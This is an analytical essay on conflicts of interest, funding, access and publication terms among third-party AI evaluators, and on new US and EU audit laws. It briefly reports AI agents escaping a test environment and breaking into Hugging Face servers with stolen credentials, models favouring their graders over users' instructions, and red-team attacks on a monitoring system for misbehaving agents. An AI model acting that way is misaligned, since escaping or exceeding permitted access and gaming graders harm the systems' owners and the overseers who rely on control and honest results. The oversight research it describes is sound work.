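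Back-checks work best when two honest people should get the same answer. That is true of dust readings, within some margin of error, and of many test scores and checks of whether a particular attack gets past a safeguard. The bond studies had a similar advantage, because all the agencies used comparable scales and some of the companies eventually defaulted. But two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about whether a developer's overall argument for safety is sound, and their disagreement would not show that either was biased.

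For the same reason, comparing existing AI evaluators wouldn't isolate the effect of fees. Apollo Research and METR have different funding, but they differ in many other ways, and there is no standard scale for comparing their verdicts. If one were consistently more critical, the cause could be its choice of tests or the people it hires.

An experiment with planted flaws looks more promising. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Researchers could hide flaws in copies of an AI model and ask many individual evaluators to examine them, telling a random half that their client was the developer and the other half that it was a government. Because the researchers would know the right answers, they could measure both missed flaws and false alarms. The results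 would apply only to flaws that somebody had thought of planting, but they would come from people who do this work.

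## Disclosures by AI evaluators: funding, access and editorial control

No one has yet run an experiment like that, so most of the evidence about AI evaluators comes from what they and the developers choose to disclose. Evaluators publish rules about funding, developers publish parts of their contracts, and news reports add some of the missing details. These sources are fairly good evidence of who has a conflict of interest, but much weaker evidence of capture, because people are poor judges of their own bias, as the E-Settle experiments found.

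### Who tests the models

Developers list many of their safety tests in system cards. In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched each of the 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, and outsiders did about 166, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

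Outside evaluators get their funding mainly from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments. This funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were matched by chance. Shared funders can be a problem even when none of them is a developer, because evaluators with the same backers may look for the same dangers and overlook the same ones. A second evaluation would then add less information than it seems to.

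A funder can also have ties to a developer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter commentary, gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By the newsletter's estimate, the organisation recommends about a third of AI safety funding. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. An evaluator that assessed Anthropic while relying on funding from Coefficient Giving would have a conflict of interest worth disclosing, but the family tie does not show that anyone's findings changed.

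The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. A developer that asked three evaluators and cited one looks the same as a developer that asked only one, so the mapping cannot detect opinion shopping. It also misses undisclosed payments, and some contracts make payments hard to disclose. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator would seem to need permission to disclose what it was paid. Evaluators also keep some of their own information private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to internally siloed, into which METR sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies.

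The 68% figure also counts a quick benchmark run the same as a month-long investigation, so it measures how often outsiders appear, not how much they contribute.

System cards also leave out a lot of outside work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* looked beyond them, comparing 186 developer reports with 248 third-party sources on social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and adding interviews with developers. It found the developers' own reporting sparse, often superficial and declining in some areas. Outsiders can study many of these effects in released models without a developer's help, but the developer decides who can test an unreleased model.

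### METR's money and free access

METR has published more about its finances and working terms than most evaluators. It relies on donations, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, but says it has many other supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

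METR has tightened its rule on donations. In an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that limit, an evaluator could have drawn 40% of its budget from AI company staff, and it would have found it hard to write a report that hurt their employers. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction.

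METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any remaining conflicts in the assessments they affect. A disclosure is more useful there than on a general policy page, because readers of the assessment are likely to see it.

The main exception to METR's independence is its free use of the companies' models. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word, and METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and said several companies provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could presumably pay for much of its use of public models. Its reliance on free tokens is therefore probably less important than its reliance on companies for access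 to unreleased models, which donors cannot buy.

Barnes also described a pressure from the job market. METR needs people who understand how the companies train their models, and those people could work for the companies instead, at rapidly rising pay. An employee who expects to apply for a job at one of these companies has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This incentive plausibly exists at every evaluator in the field, but nobody seems to have measured it.

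METR does publish findings that are unfavourable to AI companies. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. It had published a similar exercise on Anthropic in March. Both companies continued to work with METR afterwards, so criticism does not always end access.

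### The terms of METR's report on four companies

METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best evidence of how access affects an evaluator. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing certain evaluations, so the new terms gave it considerably more independence.

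However, METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Because companies could leave silently, an outsider cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. If five companies began such an exercise and the one with the most alarming results left, the report could be accurate about the other four and still make the industry look safer than it is, an effect similar to that of opinion shopping.

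The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it concedes that this judgment was subjective. The report omits some interesting details that supported its main claims without saying so, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment that these omissions were not highly relevant.

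METR's wish to keep good relationships with companies also affected the text. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and it left out some unflattering claims that were weakly supported. Each omission is easy to defend, since nobody wants an evaluator to publish weak accusations, but omissions made to protect relationships all favour the companies. If an evaluator has five weakly supported claims that are favourable to a company and five that are unfavourable, and it drops only some of the unfavourable ones, the report becomes too favourable without containing a false sentence. METR may have dropped weak favourable claims too, but keeping companies happy gives no reason to do that.

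The lack of safety comparisons between developers is a larger loss. A customer choosing a developer, or a government deciding which one to inspect, would want to know which is safest, and the safest company would benefit if they knew. But an evaluator that needs all four companies has a reason to avoid comparing them.

A reader commenting under METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true when only one company is involved, but if three rivals are taking part, a company that refuses might have to explain itself to journalists and politicians. The silent exit removed most of that pressure. METR evidently thought companies wouldn't join without it, and may have been right. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

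### Evaluators that developers pay

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Apollo Research charges developers a market rate and refuses pay that depends on results. Both thus reject the kind of deal that Berenson had with Duveen, although assessors paid by developers still want to be hired again.

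Apollo Research also refuses grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and accepts only contract fees from them. Without this rule, a developer could reward a lenient evaluator with a research grant that had no formal connection to any verdict, much as Enron was said to have rewarded Arthur Andersen with consulting work. Apollo presents its fees as the right arrangement until the field develops something better.

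Some evaluators have products to sell. Apollo's website advertises one called Watcher, and the nonprofit Transluce offers Docent, which helps people analyse the behaviour of AI agents. If a developer buys the product, the evaluator has product sales to lose as well as an evaluation contract. Evaluators could easily state in each report whether the company they assessed is also a customer for their products.

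Working closely with a developer can create a conflict even without a sale. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced an investigation into whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control. Apollo had previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test the training methods meant to prevent such behaviour. An evaluator that has helped to examine a method may be slow to conclude later that it fails. However, the same collaboration showed that OpenAI's models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as training progressed. The partnership therefore did not prevent a result that was probably unwelcome to OpenAI.

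Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, is closer to a contractor. It will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs and will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If so, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it would also mean that the owners of a company examining OpenAI's models know what OpenAI might pay for that company. Goodfire's work may be very useful for safety, but outsiders should not treat it as certification.

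Developers also pay for the tests themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists OpenAI as a client that paid to develop the benchmark in 2024 and 2025, and for an audit of its data and a tool for checking solutions to open problems in 2026. It also lists Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, which later paid for an evaluation of its own mathematics system on the same benchmark.

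A developer that commissions a benchmark can influence which abilities it measures, and may know the problems better than its competitors. But a mathematics score doesn't certify that a model is safe, and customers can discover fairly soon if a model is worse at mathematics than its score suggests. Epoch AI's list of engagements is a good example for other evaluators because it gives the client, the year and the work. Its main limitation is that it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

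| Evaluator | Interest in the developers it assesses | What it discloses or promises |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free tokens, access to unreleased models | Takes no money from AI companies or their staff, reports remaining conflicts in each assessment |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, possible customers for Watcher | Refuses result-based pay and outside grants, excludes staff with a financial interest |
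| Transluce | Access to unreleased models, possible customers for Docent | Has a published policy on independence |
| Goodfire | Work for OpenAI's researchers, a reported takeover approach | Plans to publish findings as the work proceeds |
| Epoch AI | Paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Lists its clients, possibly without the smallest contracts |

### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator's financial conflict of interest would worry readers less if they could be sure that it was free to publish its findings. But OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 required an assessor to submit any publication to OpenAI and obtain written approval first. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it named reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that had appeared after such a review. However, the clause did not limit the grounds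 on which OpenAI could refuse approval, and the assessor's own work counted as confidential information.

The terms had improved a year later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

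According to the Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. When Apollo removes something, it may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can use what it learns in conversation with employees only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can report that it declined.

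The right to report a refusal is valuable because it lets readers see when a company has withheld something. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report could not see this because its redactions were unmarked. Even with this right, Apollo can reach a conclusion whose evidence no outsider can examine.

The programme also gives evaluators less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards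 for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The pre-approved list seems the most serious of these restrictions. An employee with bad news may want to tell an outsider before telling a manager, and under these terms the company would find out first. OpenAI's staff also had a recent reason to be cautious about talking to evaluators.

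### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

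*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had done.

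Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and said they feared that communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) confirms that OpenAI dismissed them the week before it published its statement on 9 October.

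EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some of the researchers had talked to the outside safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt through disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to the report, OpenAI's security team discovered this after asking the researchers to unlock their own phones. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. OpenAI reportedly considered Signal an unapproved channel but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

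These accounts could both describe the same messages. Korbak complains of a dispute over how he communicated with METR, and OpenAI says the researchers broke rules on handling information. A company that lets outsiders see unreleased models has good reason to care how its staff send them information, and disappearing messages leave no record for anyone to check. But OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate or whether OpenAI would have treated employees less critical of the company the same way for a similar breach.

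METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident before the dismissals, so they could not have influenced it, but they could affect the next investigation. Evaluators learn a great deal from employees who volunteer information. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them reportedly over contact with an evaluator, may decide to say as little as possible, whatever OpenAI's motives were. Fear alone kept Christopher Rothko quiet about the Knoedler painting.

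### The developers' case for controlling assessments

Developers argue that they should decide when and how outsiders assess their models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, makes this argument most fully. It says developers should bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, how people will use it, the risk, and the assessors' qualifications. It also says outside assessment complements internal work and cannot replace it.

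The Forum gives several practical reasons. Internal teams know their systems best. Few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, their methods vary in quality, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Tests on an unfinished model may measure quirks that will be gone by release. A model that is far from any dangerous ability may need only a targeted check, while one near a threshold could benefit from outsiders who bring their own methods.

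Security is the most persuasive reason. Some tests need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which could do a lot of damage if stolen. The Forum would therefore give assessors only the minimum information they need and require them to show that they can protect it. METR's experience supports this concern. It reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case, but future attackers might.

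Developers also want time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period. Software security researchers commonly follow the same practice, because attackers can use a published flaw until somebody fixes it. But the public then learns about a problem at the same time as the company's assurance that it is gone. When METR and Redwood reported on OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI said that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting the version in use. According to EconoTimes, METR had not evaluated that claim.

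These arguments justify vetting assessors, using secure rooms and delaying some details, but they don't justify letting the developer choose the assessor. Someone else could check an organisation's expertise and security, and could schedule the work for when the model is nearly finished. The developer knows best when a test would be informative or embarrassing, and a rule that lets it choose the timing can't separate a wish for useful results from a wish to avoid bad ones. The Forum lists independent judgement among the features of an effective assessment, but doesn't explain how to protect it when the developer chooses and pays the assessor.

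Its warning about scarce expertise is still serious. If a government assigned unqualified assessors, their reports would be independent but wrong. And if an incompetent assessor leaked a model that lacked safeguards, the leak could do more harm than any lenient report.

### Whether any verdict has been bought

There is no known case of an AI developer buying a favourable verdict from an outside evaluator. The public record shows no arrangement like Berenson's share of Duveen's sales or the commissions that Werner Spies reportedly received on forged Ernsts.

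The influence of dependence on access has the best evidence, since METR has admitted that it affected the design of a major assessment and some of the wording. This does not amount to capture, because no one has shown that METR's conclusions were too lenient. Editorial control has also had visible effects. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October 2026 assessment, and companies cut details from the Frontier Risk Report.

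Fees, product sales and paid benchmarks are documented, but their effect on any AI verdict is only plausible. The experiments with paid agents and auditors make some bias likely, though nobody has tested AI evaluators for it. The evidence on staff moves and equity is thinner still, and consists mostly of rules against such conflicts. The rules show that evaluators take the danger seriously, but not how often the conflicts arise. The OpenAI dismissals suggest that an employee can lose a job in a dispute over contact with an evaluator. This risk to evaluators' sources is documented, but its influence on evaluators themselves is a guess.

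Evaluators have published a fair amount of criticism, such as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. This is evidence that developers do not control everything evaluators write. But the published reports are a selected sample. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, an assessor might not have been free to disclose that the company had refused to approve its report.

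The absence of known cases is also less reassuring than it would be in an older field. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of its unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. The Knoedler forgeries took far longer than that to come to light.

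## Laws and contracts: who selects, pays and protects AI certifiers

Most outside evaluation of AI is still voluntary for developers. American lawmakers began to change this in 2026. Illinois ordered the biggest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, Connecticut and California decided to officially recognize private verifiers, and members of Congress introduced a bill to license them nationally. None of these audit rules had taken effect by December 2026, so the texts show what incentives certifiers will have but not how they will behave.

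### The rules and where they stand

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already made large developers report on safety, but Illinois is the first state to require audits. The audit requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

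The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would require large developers to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, so it could replace the Illinois audit. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

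Connecticut's pilot is part of a wider AI law, *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), which Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* dates to 27 May. The state may approve up to five IVOs from July 2027 to June 2030, and developers can choose whether to use them.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it as having failed. An earlier plan to shield verified developers from liability did fail. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 how to designate IVOs, but does not require anyone to hire one. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing,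 according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Connecticut | California SB 813 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
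| Who selects the certifier? | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, from approved IVOs | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer may, but not by result | Not stated | Not stated | Developer may, but not by result | Not stated |
| Who licenses and removes it? | Nobody | Commerce Department | Department of Consumer Protection | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| What does the public see? | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Left to agreements with each IVO | No duty to publish verdicts | Summaries where needed to manage risk |
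| What does the developer gain legally? | Meets a duty | Meets a duty | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Evidence in lawsuits over harm | Helps show compliance with the AI Act |
| What protects the certifier? | Nothing specific | Immunity from most claims after a catastrophe | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Promise not to retaliate |

### Developers still choose the certifier

All five sets of rules let the developer choose its certifier. AI Frontiers objects that an IVO that developers select and pay has a financial incentive that may conflict with high standards. It would prefer to require developers to buy liability insurance.

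The essay also presents the case for IVOs, which it traces to the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. In this argument, legislators and agencies understand the most advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and fixed rules soon fall behind. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to keep their standards up. The point about expertise is good, but the point about competition is weaker because the verifiers' customers are the developers they judge. Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing "competing verification organizations". The economic models suggest that such competition helps only if something stops developers from picking the most lenient verifier.

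Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the result. That rules out a deal like Berenson's with Duveen, but an auditor may still want to please the client or be hired again. The Illinois General Assembly set no limit on how long a developer may keep the same auditor. Even the old audit system in Gujarat, which worked very badly, made plants change audit firms after three years.

The Illinois act also bars an auditor if either side has "a financial interest in the other party", but does not define the phrase. The phrase can't include the audit fee, which the act allows, and it surely includes shares. Whether it would cover an evaluator that also sells software to the developer is less clear, as is whether it would cover one that gets free use of the developer's models, as METR does under its own conflict policy.

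The act reduces opinion shopping by requiring the developer to publish a version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But a developer can still shop before signing a contract. For example, it could ask five firms how they would interpret a vague commitment in its safety policy, then hire the most lenient. The act doesn't require the developer to name the other four firms, or to report that it dismissed an auditor partway through an audit.

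Developers that sign the EU Code may do without an outside evaluator if their model is similar enough to another that they have already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers low pay or poor access is more likely to find none and so qualify for it.

The White House accord with AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, leaves even more open. It asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that their safeguards work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or accept an assignment that leaves out the biggest risks.

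The criticism seems fair, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and her proposed remedies include accreditation. Other commentators on these rules also stand to gain from them. Apollo Research sells evaluations, and law firms such as Skadden, which published the note by Levi and colleagues, advise companies on new laws. Accountants are entering the market too. Desai describes a joint product from an accountants' association and the company AIUC that combines a standard security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Hardly anyone who sells audits will argue that audits are unnecessary, so their support for a mandate is weak evidence, but their advice on how to audit properly is more useful.

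### Licensing and removing a certifier

Illinois does not license AI auditors, so the developer has to find one with "demonstrated competence" that follows generally accepted auditing standards. AI evaluation does not yet have settled standards like those in accounting. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An auditor could therefore check a company's paperwork according to accepted practice and still learn little about its models.

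The FRONTIER Act would be much stricter with IVOs. An applicant would have to submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would set conflict-of-interest rules and make IVOs report where their money comes from.

The department would also have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had verified models whose risks turned out to be poorly controlled. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending every fix they can think of, making the important ones harder to identify.

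Licensing deters leniency only if the government finds out about lenient verdicts, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal most of them. The bill partly addresses this by letting the department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The back-checks in Gujarat were similar but routine, whereas repeat assessments under the bill would happen only when an official ordered them. The official could also tell the developer to obtain the new assessment, and the bill does not give anyone else the choice of assessor.

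The department might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed, since the largest developers would still need an IVO by law. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they remain.

Connecticut's commissioner of consumer protection can remove an IVO if, among other reasons, a serious flaw in its methods led to a verified model causing the type of harm the verification was meant to prevent. But the state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts, which is too soon to learn much from accidents.

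Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict IVO and a lenient one each verify 20 models. Each model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in a given year if the strict IVO passed it, and a 4% chance if the lenient one did. After 18 months, there would be a 29% chance that none of the lenient IVO's models had caused serious harm (0.96³⁰), and a 45% chance that at least one of the strict IVO's had (1 − 0.98³⁰). The state could easily mistake the lenient IVO for the better one.

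California has yet to write its rules for removing an IVO, but SB 813 requires the agency to consider conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security. The law on the auditors' register became weaker as it passed through the legislature. According to CalMatters, an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law mentions neither limit. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit, and from having interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, so an auditor might start job talks with the company as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can avoid some of the law's independence rules, on the ground that they already answer to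 their own board.

### What the certifier has to judge

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has published a safety framework on the required topics and followed it, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so one with high thresholds could release a riskier model than a rival and still get a clean audit.

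With this narrow scope, a back-check could catch a biased auditor, because whether a company ran the tests it promised is largely a question of fact. But customers may hear that a developer passed its safety audit and assume that its models are safe.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to answer a much larger question, whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is one in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails. There is no accepted method for telling these cases apart. An IVO could therefore please its client without lying, by making optimistic assumptions, and the experiments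 suggest it might sincerely believe them.

In Connecticut, each applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets. In the original theory of IVOs, as AI Frontiers describes it, the state chooses the outcomes and the verifiers compete to achieve them. Connecticut's version gives applicants that hope to attract clients a reason to propose targets that are easy to meet. The consumer protection department has to spot and reject such targets, and it must run the pilot "within available appropriations".

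### Who sees the verdict

In Illinois the developer receives the audit report, redacts it, publishes the redacted version with a summary and sends that version to the state. The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It must also describe and justify the redactions as far as it can. But the attorney general has no general right to see the full report, so officials could find it hard to tell whether a developer had interpreted "trade secret" too broadly.

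The FRONTIER Act handles this better for IVOs. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any serious limits on what it was allowed to see. Officials could ask for the full text and challenge redactions in the public version. If the IVO later decided that a favourable verdict no longer held, it would have seven days to file a new report. These rules would make it very difficult for a developer to hide a bad result. The government could still hide one, because the bill exempts the reports it receives from freedom of information requests.

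Evaluators have also written voluntary rules. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, covers access, pay that depends on results, when evaluators should step aside, and what they should disclose. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, bases its own principles on AEF-1 and bars redactions that hide unfavourable results. Apollo Research obtained a similar promise from OpenAI for its assessment inside the company. An evaluator with published principles can point to them when a client asks for a redaction, which is easier than arguing each case from scratch. But a developer that dislikes the principles can hire someone else, so the principles work best if most good evaluators adopt them.

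### What a favourable verdict is worth in court

Connecticut and California encourage developers to seek voluntary verification by making it useful in lawsuits. In Connecticut, if someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model, the developer can show the court that an IVO had verified the model against that kind of harm. The developer can't use the verification to defend against enforcement by the state. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required.

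Those exceptions are sensible. The one about misleading the IVO is especially useful because a developer that deceived its certifier would lose the legal benefit it wanted.

The California law is looser. In a suit over harm caused by AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. This wording covers whether an audit was done, not what it found, so a developer might try to get credit for commissioning an audit that went badly, although the person suing would presumably ask to see the findings.

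Both laws make a certificate more valuable, which should persuade more developers to accept scrutiny. But, as with the autograph label on a Brueghel, it also increases what a developer would gain from a lenient IVO. California's original plan would have made a certificate far more valuable, because a full shield from liability could be worth billions of dollars to a developer. Dropping that shield probably made the law less attractive to developers but also reduced the temptation to corrupt the process.

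### The legal risks of evaluating AI

Evaluators who work without the developer's permission face the most obvious risk. Testing a model's safeguards involves trying to get around them, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. A tester who does it anyway breaks a contract. The developer can close the account immediately, without going to court, and the tester then can't finish the work or repeat it on the next model. The developer might also sue for breach of contract or, in some circumstances, under computer misuse laws.

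People who test AI systems can lose their accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce scenes and characters from well-known films. Southen was investigating copyright, not safety, but a safety researcher could lose an account in the same way.

An invited evaluator has more to fear from the confidentiality agreement than from the terms of service. The Illinois act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on their auditors, restrict note-taking and make them read documents on the premises. It gives auditors no right to report alarming findings directly to the state. After the auditor writes its report, the developer has up to 30 days to publish a redacted version. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within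 72 hours, but it would not place the same duty on the bill's ordinary yearly auditors.

The Illinois act also does little for employees who want to help an auditor. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues. It does not list outside auditors, so it would not clearly protect someone in the position Tomek Korbak described at OpenAI. The act gives auditors access to "materials" without mentioning staff, whereas the federal bill includes "personnel". This omission is serious if Maurice Chiodo is right that auditors learn more from people than from documents.

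Evaluators could also face lawsuits from people who relied on a favourable verdict. For example, a hospital might buy an AI system after reading a published audit, and the system might then do damage that the auditor should have foreseen. The hospital has no contract with the auditor, and American courts have long been reluctant to allow such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly certified a company's balance sheet were not liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on it, though they could still be liable for fraud. Some courts have since allowed claims by people who the accountant knew would rely on the work. A law requiring audits to be published may make it easier to prove that an auditor knew this.

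Even then, the hospital would have to show that the auditor fell below the standard of its profession, which would be hard while AI auditing has no such standard. But a certifier can win nearly every case and still be unable to afford the cost of defending them, as the art boards discovered before they closed.

There appears to be no public record of an AI developer suing an outside evaluator over its safety findings. The nearest example is a 2023 suit in which the company that runs X, formerly Twitter, used its terms of service against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that it was about punishing the group for its speech.

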